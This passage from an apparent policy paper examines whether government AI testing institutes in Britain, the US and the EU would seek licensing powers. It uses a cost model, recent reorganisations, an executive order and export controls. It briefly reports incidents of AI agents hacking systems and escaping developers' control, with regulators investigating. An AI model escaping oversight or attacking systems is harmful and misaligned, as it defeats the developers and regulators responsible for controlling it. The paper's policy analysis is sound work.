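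### When a veto is worth asking for

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let G be the budget and influence an institute would gain from a veto, C the cooperation it would lose, and B the extra blame it would expect to bear. Its leaders seek a veto only if

G > C + B

Professional identity and career hopes do not appear separately, but they affect how heavily the leaders weigh each term.

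Suppose the leaders value everything in millions of pounds a year. They think a veto would be worth 40 in budget and influence. They test twelve models a year under voluntary agreements and value each evaluation at 5. If they campaigned for a veto, they would expect companies to withhold five of those models, so C is 25. As licensers, they would expect one wrong refusal every two years, costing 10 each time, and one wrong approval every ten years, costing 200. These average 5 + 20 a year, so B is also 25. The costs total 50, which is more than the 40 they would gain, so the leaders don't campaign for a veto.

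Now suppose an access-only mandate already exists. The companies must submit all twelve models whatever the leaders campaign for, but they can still tell their engineers to be less helpful, a loss of 5 for the institution. Expected blame (B) is unchanged, so the total loss falls to 30 and a veto becomes worth having. If the loss from a wrong approval were 400 instead of 200, however, B would rise to 45 and the leaders would not campaign for a veto, even with the mandate in place.

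| | Voluntary testing | Access-only mandate | Access-only mandate, costlier mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in budget and influence (G) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperation lost (C) | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Extra blame (B) | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| Net gain from a veto | −10 | +10 | −10 |

With these numbers, the mandate changes the leaders' decision only if B is between 15 and 35. Below 15 they would want a veto even under voluntary testing, and above 35 they would not want one either way. So evidence from today's voluntary institutes probably overstates how reluctant a compulsory tester would be to have a veto, but only insofar as the institutes' reluctance comes from concern about access. Compulsory testing might also reduce B a little, because people would blame an institute that had tested every model for a disaster even if it had no veto.

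The rule leaves out the chance of failure. Companies would take offence as soon as the leaders asked for a veto, but the leaders would get the gain and the blame only if the legislature agreed. If the chance of success is *p*, asking is worthwhile only when *p*(G − B) > C. In the middle column that means 15*p* > 5, or a better than one-in-three chance. A disaster could raise *p* enough that an institute that had said nothing about licensing for years would come out in favour within weeks, without anyone there having changed their mind about the merits of licensing.

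### How the British institute has described its job

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of what is now the AI Security Institute, states that the institute "is not a regulator". The institute would not designate any system as safe or "hold responsibility for any release decisions".

Hood would recognise this as a way of avoiding blame, because it makes somebody else responsible in advance for any bad release. Another, innocent explanation is that a body should not certify a model as safe if it cannot tell whether it is. The paper warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of what a model can do or to establish that its safeguards work.

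Ministers published that paper, so it is better evidence of what they wanted than of what the testers did. The institute set out its own approach to evaluations in February 2024. According to a summary by techUK (2024), a trade association, the tests were early warnings rather than stamps of approval, and the institute was a "supplementary layer of oversight". But a new government body could hardly contradict its ministers three months after they created it, so this is not strong evidence of the staff's preferences either.

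The two statements may matter more as promises. Companies gave their models to a body that had said it would not regulate them. If its leaders later asked for a veto, the companies could fairly complain that the terms had changed. The founding paper did leave room for another body to license models, because the institute was to supply evidence and technical tools for regulation.

### Testers and the companies they come from

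People move between the institutes and the companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded a research nonprofit, and later joined the US centre. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving government in 2025. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at Google DeepMind. The institutes also recruit from outside AI companies. Transformer reported that the British institute's interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

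A background in industry can also be a political liability. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as head of the US centre four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Rival companies may suspect a tester with ties to one company of favouring it, and people outside the industry may suspect the tester of favouring the industry as a whole.

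None of these moves establishes that anyone softened a test. The stronger criticism is that a testing institution can depend on the companies it tests. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders could detect AI systems operating beyond human control, drawing on 14 interviews with specialists. It argues for international monitoring that is independent of the leading developers, and identifies sustained funding from outside the industry as the most valuable structural change. The paper does not criticise the British institute, which taxpayers fund. But a publicly funded tester may still need a company's permission to examine a model, which leaves it poorly placed to discover what the company would rather hide.

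The counterargument is that closeness to developers gave the institute access that almost no other outsider had. When the government founded the institute, it observed that most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies and that nobody outside could verify the results. Within about a year, the testers were working with non-public tools and details of safeguards. Even Bollinger and colleagues want to use the AI testing institutes to reach data that outside investigators cannot see, so their more independent monitor would rely partly on the institutes' good relations with developers.

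That reply was convincing in 2023, when the alternative was to see almost nothing. It would be much weaker under a mandate, because the law would provide most of the access that had depended on good relations with the companies. An institution that still avoided all criticism of them would need a different justification.

### The case that agencies want more power

William Niskanen, an American economist, gave the best-known argument that agencies want to grow. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) he assumed that officials want bigger budgets, which bring prestige, promotions and patronage. An agency knows its own costs much better than the legislature that funds it, so it can get more money than the public would want to spend. In the simplest version of his model, it can produce up to twice the ideal amount. Licensing would need far more staff than testing, so on this view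 the institute's leaders should be the keenest supporters of licensing.

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, replied in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials gain little from a large budget that mostly pays for routine work. They would rather run a small, expert unit close to the centre of power. That describes the British institute fairly well, since its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. Someone in that position is unlikely to prefer supervising a department that processes licence applications.

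All three theories predict that an institute will accept more money for testing, so a growing budget is not evidence for one over the others. Cases where money and responsibility don't increase together are more informative. H.R. 9363, for example, would give the US centre more money but ban its director from regulating. Niskanen's theory predicts that the centre's leaders would take the money and resent the ban, while Wilson's predicts that the ban would relieve them. If the Commerce Department carries out the bill's proposed study of the centre's authority, the centre's advice would also provide a record of some of its preferences.

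Retired officials are another source of evidence. They no longer need access or fear blame for a decision, so if most of them support licensing, their old jobs probably discouraged them from supporting it. The count would have to exclude anyone who now works for a developer.

The evidence so far is thin. None of the 34 new posts requested for the US centre is for a lawyer, which fits Wilson's theory better than Niskanen's. But budget requests go through the Commerce Department and the White House, and either could have removed any legal posts the centre had proposed.

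### What the EU AI Office has done with both jobs

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to test models and act on the results. According to the Commission, the Office can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. An evaluation can extend to the source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

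A developer can release a model without asking the Office first, so this is not licensing. But it goes well beyond an access-only mandate, because a bad test result can lead to a model being taken off the market.

The AI Office has started gently. If fear of losing access were the main thing holding testers back, a body with its powers should be noticeably bolder. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office's supervision was "very cooperative" until August. The Commission still calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

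Mätzler dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies.

The Office then turned to the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about them before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). In early November it asked both companies how many incidents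 had occurred and which were in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The next step may be harsher. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said the institution had at that point "only sent requests for information", so in its first four months the Office had used the mildest of its powers.

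Fear of blame could explain this caution. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Virkkunen has also said that a company that thinks its own system is very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. That advice is reasonable, but it leaves the decision with the company, even though the commissioner's own officials can have a model withdrawn.

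There are also more ordinary explanations. Four months is a short time for a regulator that expects to end up in court, and the law is unclear. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests in which the hacks happened, but Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

The Office was also short of resources for testing. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In September the Commission was still building secure environments to examine the most advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. In an open letter, several research and advocacy groups complained that the most demanding obligations rely on what developers declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to check these claims, as well as full use of the Office's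 powers (summarised by Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Europe has therefore reversed the order in the stepping-stone prediction. It gave officials the power to remove a model before they had the facilities to test one properly. Its experience is useful evidence about how a body behaves once it can both test and remove models, but it can't show whether testing leads a government to want the power of removal.

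Soares quotes Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, who expects the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". If Touzet is right, the decision on formal proceedings will affect more than the two companies, because developers and officials will learn from it whether requests for information have consequences.

### Should the tester and the licenser be the same body?

The main argument for combining testing and licensing is that test results would reach the person who decides. The US centre's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision to restrict Anthropic's models. A single body could not so easily ignore its own testers. It could also require another test when a result was unclear, and make release depend on it.

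One argument for separation is that engineers may say less about a safeguard's weaknesses to a body that can withdraw the product. There is little evidence of this in Europe so far. The Commission missed some incidents, but not necessarily because the threat of fines had silenced companies. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

Keeping testing separate from licensing also protects the tests from the influence of licensing decisions. A body that has approved a model has a reason not to find a serious flaw in it later. This is why the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, does not also regulate airlines. A licenser may also favour tests that will stand up in court over exploratory ones that might uncover unforeseen dangers.

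The AI Office has both jobs by law but shares much of the testing with others. Developers of the most capable models must use outside experts, ENISA runs its own tests, and a scientific panel, drawn mostly from academia, advises the Office. The European Commission convened a special meeting of that panel in October 2026 to discuss loss-of-control incidents.

Separate testing and licensing bodies, firmly linked by law, look like the better design. The law could require the licenser to wait for the tester's findings and to explain in writing any decision that went against them. That would give the tests influence without making the testers responsible for every approval.

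Having another agency make the decisions would also shift most of the blame for mistakes away from the testers. In the worked example, an institute facing more serious mistakes would not want a veto even under a mandate, because the expected blame was 45. If it instead kept only 5 of that blame, lost another 5 in cooperation, and gained 15 in influence because decisions now depended on its results, it would come out ahead by 5. Its leaders could then have good reason to support giving another agency a veto that they would never seek for themselves.

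## How the AI testing institutes have changed since 2023

People outside the institutes have usually decided what happens to them, whatever the institutes' leaders wanted. Since 2023, presidents, ministers and White House staff have renamed the American and British institutes, rewritten their tasks and replaced their leaders without a vote in either legislature. A new name may or may not bring a new purpose, so it helps to sort these decisions into the four modes described earlier: layering, drift, conversion and displacement. Testing was voluntary in both countries throughout, so this history is only indirect evidence of what would happen to an institute whose tests were mandatory.

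### The US centre from safety to standards

In November 2023 the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, following President Biden's executive order of 30 October. NIST had already begun evaluating AI during Trump's first term, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The institute's creation was a case of layering, because it joined NIST's older laboratories without replacing any of them.

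Biden's order also used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and the requirement lost its legal basis. The voluntary institute survived, with staff, signed agreements and money from Congress, whereas the reporting requirement had depended on the order alone. Compulsory testing based only on an executive order could end just as quickly.

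On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, he complained of regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to impose limits on anyone. Its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers and conducting unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign models and resist what the administration considered excessive regulation by foreign governments.

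This was a partial conversion, since the institute stayed within NIST but acquired new purposes. Investing News Network saw a sharp ideological break, while Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the focus on security and model evaluation and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority. The testing record supports Carson's reading, as NIST lists a joint test with the British institute before the change and an evaluation of DeepSeek's models after it. The instruction to resist foreign regulation was a clearer break, and following it would make it harder for the centre to recommend binding rules at home.

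### Two directors in four months

The White House removed Collin Burns after four days as director of CAISI in April 2026, once it realised that he used to work for Anthropic, according to Washington Post reporting cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned in July.

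A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while he considered candidates for the permanent job. In November, ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

Burns's removal doesn't fit any of the four modes, because the centre's rules and tasks stayed the same. It is weak evidence of conversion, even though a director influences what the centre tests, because two sources told Transformer that the centre carried on testing models much as before. It is better evidence of who controlled the centre, since the White House overruled the Commerce Department's choice of director.

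The long vacancy contributed to drift. Models became much more capable in 2026, while the centre's annual appropriation stayed at $10 million and nobody led it full time. Whether this counts as drift is open to dispute, because the centre also received a government loan and signed agreements with more companies that year. Even so, an acting head who also runs all of NIST has less time to argue for the centre's budget or its role in a crisis.

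### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026, partly in response to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. The order creates a new process for the government to examine models before release and puts security agencies in charge of it.

The order required the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA, its cybersecurity agency) to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities within 60 days, by 1 August. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

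The same departments had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners do.

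Suppose the imaginary developer from the waterworks example plans to release its model to a group of utilities on 1 May and to the public on 1 June. If the developer takes part, government testers could have the model from 1 April. If they find that the model can attack a waterworks, they can warn the developer and help choose which utilities receive it, but the order gives them no power to stop either release. The developer could offer five days of access instead of 30, because the order sets a maximum but no minimum.

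Under section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than a ban on licensing, because Congress could still pass a licensing law and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The order is weaker than an access-only mandate because developers don't have to submit anything. But as Breaking Defense (2026) points out, they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments. The article quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who objected that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all". His objection is fair for released models, which the NSA can obtain as any customer can, but the NSA would normally still need the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model.

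The bargaining over the length of the order's voluntary access window suggests that companies did not feel free to ignore it. A rejected May draft allowed 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). David Sacks dropped his opposition after the White House cut the window to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Brennan Center also expected developers to fear legal or financial retaliation if they released a model without the government's approval.

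Those who predict that testing will lead to licensing and those who predict that it will replace licensing could both cite the order as support. The law firm Skadden suggested that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* described it as an "early look" at powerful models and stressed that it created no licensing. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order didn't define a covered model or provide new money for the work, practical gaps that matter for either prediction.

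### How the order moved work away from the centre

The order never mentions the US centre. The departments in charge must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the tests and the framework. According to BGR Group, this role was a late addition. The NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce when deciding whether a particular model is covered.

The centre had been testing unreleased models since 2024, so the government already had a civilian channel for this work, though it was easy to overlook. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing advanced models before deployment, although the centre had signed new testing agreements under the same administration a month earlier.

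The centre still leads unclassified evaluations, according to its official NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. These include evaluations of biological and chemical risks, which the order's cyber tests do not cover. Reuters reported in October that the centre also had a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

On paper, the order was layering, because it added a classified channel and left the civilian one in place. It could become displacement if developers start sending their models to the NSA first and treat the centre's tests as optional. Which body gets a new model first, and whose findings officials use when the two disagree, would be better evidence of displacement than the number of models tested, since both channels could test many models in either case.

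The change also weakens the argument that testing builds the staff for a later licensing authority. If Congress built that authority around the Treasury, CISA and the NSA, much of the experience in testing models would be in another department. According to the Brennan Center, the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third, and the Treasury lacked the expertise to lead government-wide work on AI risks. The NSA has deep expertise in hacking, but that doesn't necessarily prepare it to judge how well a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

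Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also objects that the NSA both helps to write the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres do not depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This would return some work to the civilian side but leave the final decision on models with the security agencies.

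The White House announced Gold Eagle, the order's clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, on 14 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The White House showed companies a draft of the testing framework on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### How export law stopped two models

On 12 June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the legal basis was the bureau's power over exports of sensitive technology. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, which can find security flaws in software. Another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on this kind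 of work.

A ban on only foreign users led Anthropic to suspend its newest models altogether, probably because switching a model off for everyone is the safest way to comply. An AI company usually doesn't know the nationality of each person who uses its models, and its own engineers may be foreign nationals too.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave the Commerce Department its main export-control powers. It exempts officials who use these powers from the usual requirements to invite public comment and from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agencies in court. Export officials can therefore act faster and with much less explanation than a licensing authority, which would probably have to defend a refusal before a judge, with evidence.

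Courts can still restrain the government on constitutional grounds. In February 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop contract terms that restricted the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge concluded that this was unconstitutional.

The June suspension was a conversion of export law, not of the testing institute. Officials used a law meant mainly to keep technology from foreign rivals to halt an American company's product at home. This fits Mahoney and Thelen's prediction that wide discretion lets officials change what a rule does without changing its wording. The practical effect was much closer to a veto on release than to an export control, though one could argue that officials used the law for its ordinary purpose, since they feared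 what foreign adversaries would do with the models.

This power to block came from an existing law, not from testing. The centre seems to have examined the model only days earlier, but the apparent trigger was a tip from a competitor or another outside company. Fall later joined talks with Anthropic's executives about restoring access, according to Politico reporting relayed by Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. The testers' expertise therefore seems to have mattered more after the decision than before it. Under the stepping-stone prediction, a government needs capable testers before it can have a veto. The American government did not need them to get its veto, but it had to use that veto with little public evidence and few settled standards.

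The suspension may also affect how much access testers get. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the suspension's effects on companies' compliance. A developer might submit its next model early to avoid a sudden ban after launch, or hold it back for fear that a test result would reach the export bureau. An access-only mandate would remove that choice, but the fear would remain because export officials might still be able to veto a model even though the testers could not.

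### A third name and a White House supervisor

In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the centre soon became CAISSI. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* notes that scientists already use the word for systems that surpass humans at every mental task. But the order gave the new term the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The tasks on the centre's web page also closely match those of June 2025, so the centre's name changed without any of the four kinds of institutional change. Institutional change could still follow if officials write a narrower definition, which the order asked them to consider.

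The change in who supervised the centre mattered more. On 12 October, Reuters, citing the news website The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier, around when Burns lost his job, to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where AI decisions were made.

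On 8 November the Associated Press described informal reporting to a White House office, which may be a later stage of the same arrangement. The AP's sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

This counts as conversion if the supervisors choose which models the centre tests or what it may say, because that would make a technical body part of the president's policy staff. It does not if they only pass findings to the president more quickly, which would shorten the chain of command without changing the centre's purpose. Cairncross's part in the June halt to published assessments suggests conversion. The halt was not total, however, since by mid-November NIST was listing new guidance from the centre on responding to incidents during AI training and testing.

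In another example of layering, Trump added the Super Intelligence Force in October, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to study subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and how AI companies report breaches. If it recommends a new testing authority, the centre will have to compete for the work with the NSA and perhaps with private auditors.

### The British institute and the bill that has not come

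The British institute began as a temporary taskforce. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million, and that summer Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair. Ministers soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, they turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

The taskforce's change into a permanent body is better described as conversion than displacement. The taskforce ceased to exist, but its chair, safety researchers and research moved to the new body, which had a narrower job. Responsibility for finding uses for AI in public services, which had been part of the taskforce's mission, stayed elsewhere in the science department.

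On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse of AI. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

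If they were right, the change was mostly one of name. But the founding paper had included harms to society in the institute's remit, so leaving out bias narrowed that remit, and the team on crime was new. "Partial conversion" seems a fair description of the change. The institute kept its core work of testing the most capable models and, unlike the US centre, was not given the task of opposing foreign regulation.

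In Britain, meanwhile, Labour's 2024 manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out plans for Parliament, the government said it would seek to legislate on them. In November 2024, Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the planned law would make companies' voluntary agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body with more independence from ministers.

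Depending on its wording, such a law could have come very close to an access-only mandate. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three parts: someone can see what the company does, can require it to explain itself, and can impose consequences. A duty to allow testing would have secured much of the first part. Without a power over releases or some other penalty for dangerous results, it would have left the third largely unmet. By contrast, the paper rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation.

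By autumn 2026 the government had not introduced the bill. The result was policy drift, because models became far more capable while the institute still had no legal powers. One reason to doubt that term is that the institute's generous budget and skilled staff helped it keep up with the technology. However, these resources gave it no way to compel a company that stopped cooperating.

The missing bill doesn't fit well with Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, in which drift is most likely where many people can block a change. Labour had a majority of more than 150 seats in the House of Commons and could have passed a short testing law quickly. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill as they sought to align with the Trump administration on AI. A foreign government can therefore act as a veto player from outside Parliament.

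Another explanation, based on the substitute prediction, is that an effective voluntary institute made legislation seem less urgent. Companies kept giving the institute access while the bill was delayed, which is consistent with both this explanation and the foreign policy one. Nobody has shown that ministers would have acted sooner without the institute.

### Would a statutory testing duty have prevented these changes?

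A duty on developers doesn't limit whom a president can appoint or stop a minister from renaming a testing institute. The table covers what difference an ordinary access-only mandate would have made, and where a more detailed statute could have done more.

| Date | Change | Best label | Would a statutory testing duty have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding of the US AI Safety Institute | Layering | No; a duty would have needed a body like it |
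| June 2025 | Renaming as CAISI, with new tasks | Partial conversion | No, though a list of tasks in the statute could have limited the changes |
| April 2026 | Removal of Collin Burns | None of the four | No |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | Layering, possibly displacement | Partly, if the statute had named the centre as the recipient of models |
| 12 June 2026 | Export controls on Anthropic's models | Conversion of export law | No |
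| July 2026 | Resignation of Chris Fall and a long vacancy | Contribution to drift | No |
| Autumn 2026 | Renaming as CAISSI | None of the four | No |
| October to November 2026 | Reports of White House supervision | Possible conversion | Only if the statute had also fixed who supervises the centre |
| November 2023 | Change from British taskforce to institute | Conversion | No |
| February 2025 | British change from safety to security | Partial conversion | No, though a statutory remit could have kept bias in it |
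| 2024 to 2026 | No British bill | Drift | Passing the duty would have ended this delay |

The June order is the most important case. If an American statute had required developers to submit models to "the government", the president could have made the NSA the recipient, and the mandate would have strengthened the security agencies and weakened the centre. If the statute had instead required the centre to test each model, the president could have added a second test at the NSA but could not lawfully have ended the centre's test. Congress would have had to choose that wording before it knew which agency would later want the work.

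Protecting directors is harder. Congress could give the head of the centre a fixed term and allow removal only for misconduct, but in 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down similar protections for the heads of two agencies. A lower-ranking official might be easier to protect, but the law could not stop a director from resigning, as Fall did. A testing duty would at least continue during a vacancy, so developers would still have to hand over their models to the acting head.

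H.R. 9363, the House bill on the centre, would write it into law but keep testing voluntary. Transformer expects that legal status would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of the centre. An access-only mandate would require companies to allow testing but leave the president free to reorganise the testers. A statute would have to combine the two to preserve both the testing and the people with experience of doing it.

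A statute could also move the centre. The House bill calls for a study of taking it out of NIST, and some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, according to Transformer. One argument for a move is that the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with careful testing. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. If Congress moved the centre, it might lose some staff, but the next president would find it harder to relocate by executive order.

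## What happens when a testing regime visibly falls short

Suppose testers find in April that a model could help someone cut off a city's water, the developer releases it unchanged on 1 June, and in August somebody uses it to do so. If the law only gave testers access to the model, government records would show that they had found the danger and that nobody had the power to act on it. Legislators who wanted a veto over releases would then have a very strong argument. If the testers had instead missed the danger, the attack would be a much weaker argument for licensing, because a licensing authority using the same tests would probably have approved the model.

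The failure of a testing law can therefore lead to licensing, but only certain kinds of failure have this effect, and a failure may also go largely unnoticed.

### How a policy can undermine itself

Most research on policy feedback has examined programmes that strengthened their own support, but *When Policies Undo Themselves* (Jacobs and Weaver, 2014) describes three ways a policy can make a major change of direction more likely.

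A policy can lose support when it causes a loss that nobody anticipated and that falls on a group able to organise. The European Union's support for biofuels at first pleased farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. Some of them turned against it as its effects on land use and food prices became clearer, and the EU cut the support back but did not abolish it. An access-only mandate could lose supporters in the same way if utilities and hospitals had assumed that a tested model was safe and then had to pay for the damage from attacks.

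Politicians can also exploit voters' tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, by Patashnik and Zelizer, describes a 1988 American law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and charged the richest of them up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. After the waterworks attack, an opposition candidate could appeal to voters' losses without making false claims.

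The third mechanism is an increase in the available alternatives. A policy may last for years mainly because nobody has worked out what to replace it with. Testing would add alternatives, since a team that has measured how well forty models carry out an attack has done much of the work of deciding where a licensing authority should set its threshold. The American export controls and the EU AI Office's new powers also added alternatives in 2026.

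All three mechanisms make change more likely but don't determine its direction. Patashnik's *Limiting Policy Backlash* is about policies that generate opposition to themselves. If trade secrets leaked from a government laboratory, developers could campaign to repeal the testing mandate, which would be self-undermining feedback just as a campaign for a veto would be.

### Why a testing law may change very little

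Many policies have no strong effect on later politics in either direction. Patashnik and Zelizer call policies' capacity to remake politics "contingent, conditional, and contested", and an access-only mandate could easily have several of the weaknesses they list.

The most obvious reason a testing regime falls short is too little money. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to test intensive help in about a dozen struggling cities. To win votes, Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total funding. No city received enough to make the programme worth defending, and within a few years the government folded it into another funding stream. The US centre also has too little money, at $10 million a year, although it spends it all in one place.

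Some laws are also symbolic, letting legislators support a popular cause without imposing the burdens of real reform. An access-only mandate could serve this purpose well, because legislators could vote for AI safety without delaying any products.

A law can also leave its opponents' sources of power intact. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change how Congress passes tax bills, and lobbyists soon won new loopholes. By contrast, when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it arranged to abolish the board that had protected them from competition, so no agency was left to bring the old rules back. An access-only mandate resembles the tax reform, because developers would keep both their lobbyists and their control over releases.

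A law's origins in a crisis can weaken it later. Patashnik and Zelizer wondered whether the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking law, would still look necessary after ten years of rising markets. A testing mandate passed after a hacking scandal would face the same doubt after a few years without incidents, even if testing had prevented them.

The mandate may still survive. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research in which an American spending programme had about a 1% chance of ending in each of its first ten years, or just under 10% over the decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰). If testing bodies are similar, most would survive, though some of the survivors would have little effect. The article draws together other scholars' findings and illustrates them with two Obama-era laws, so it is a better guide to how feedback fails than to how often it does.

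### Four paths from a testing mandate

These findings and the earlier arguments about staff, records and allies together give four paths a country might follow after it mandates testing.

| Path | What happens | Evidence that would mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing through accumulated support | Testing gains staff, allies and a usable record, and the legislature adds a veto | Support for a veto grows in quiet years, and the bill relies on the institute's staff and tests |
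| Licensing through visible failure | An incident persuades people that testing alone is inadequate | Support jumps within weeks of an incident, sponsors complain that nobody could act, and the bill may give the work to another body |
| Stable testing regime | Testing satisfies the demand for action | Incidents lead to more money and more tests, while bills for a veto fail and their opponents cite the institute |
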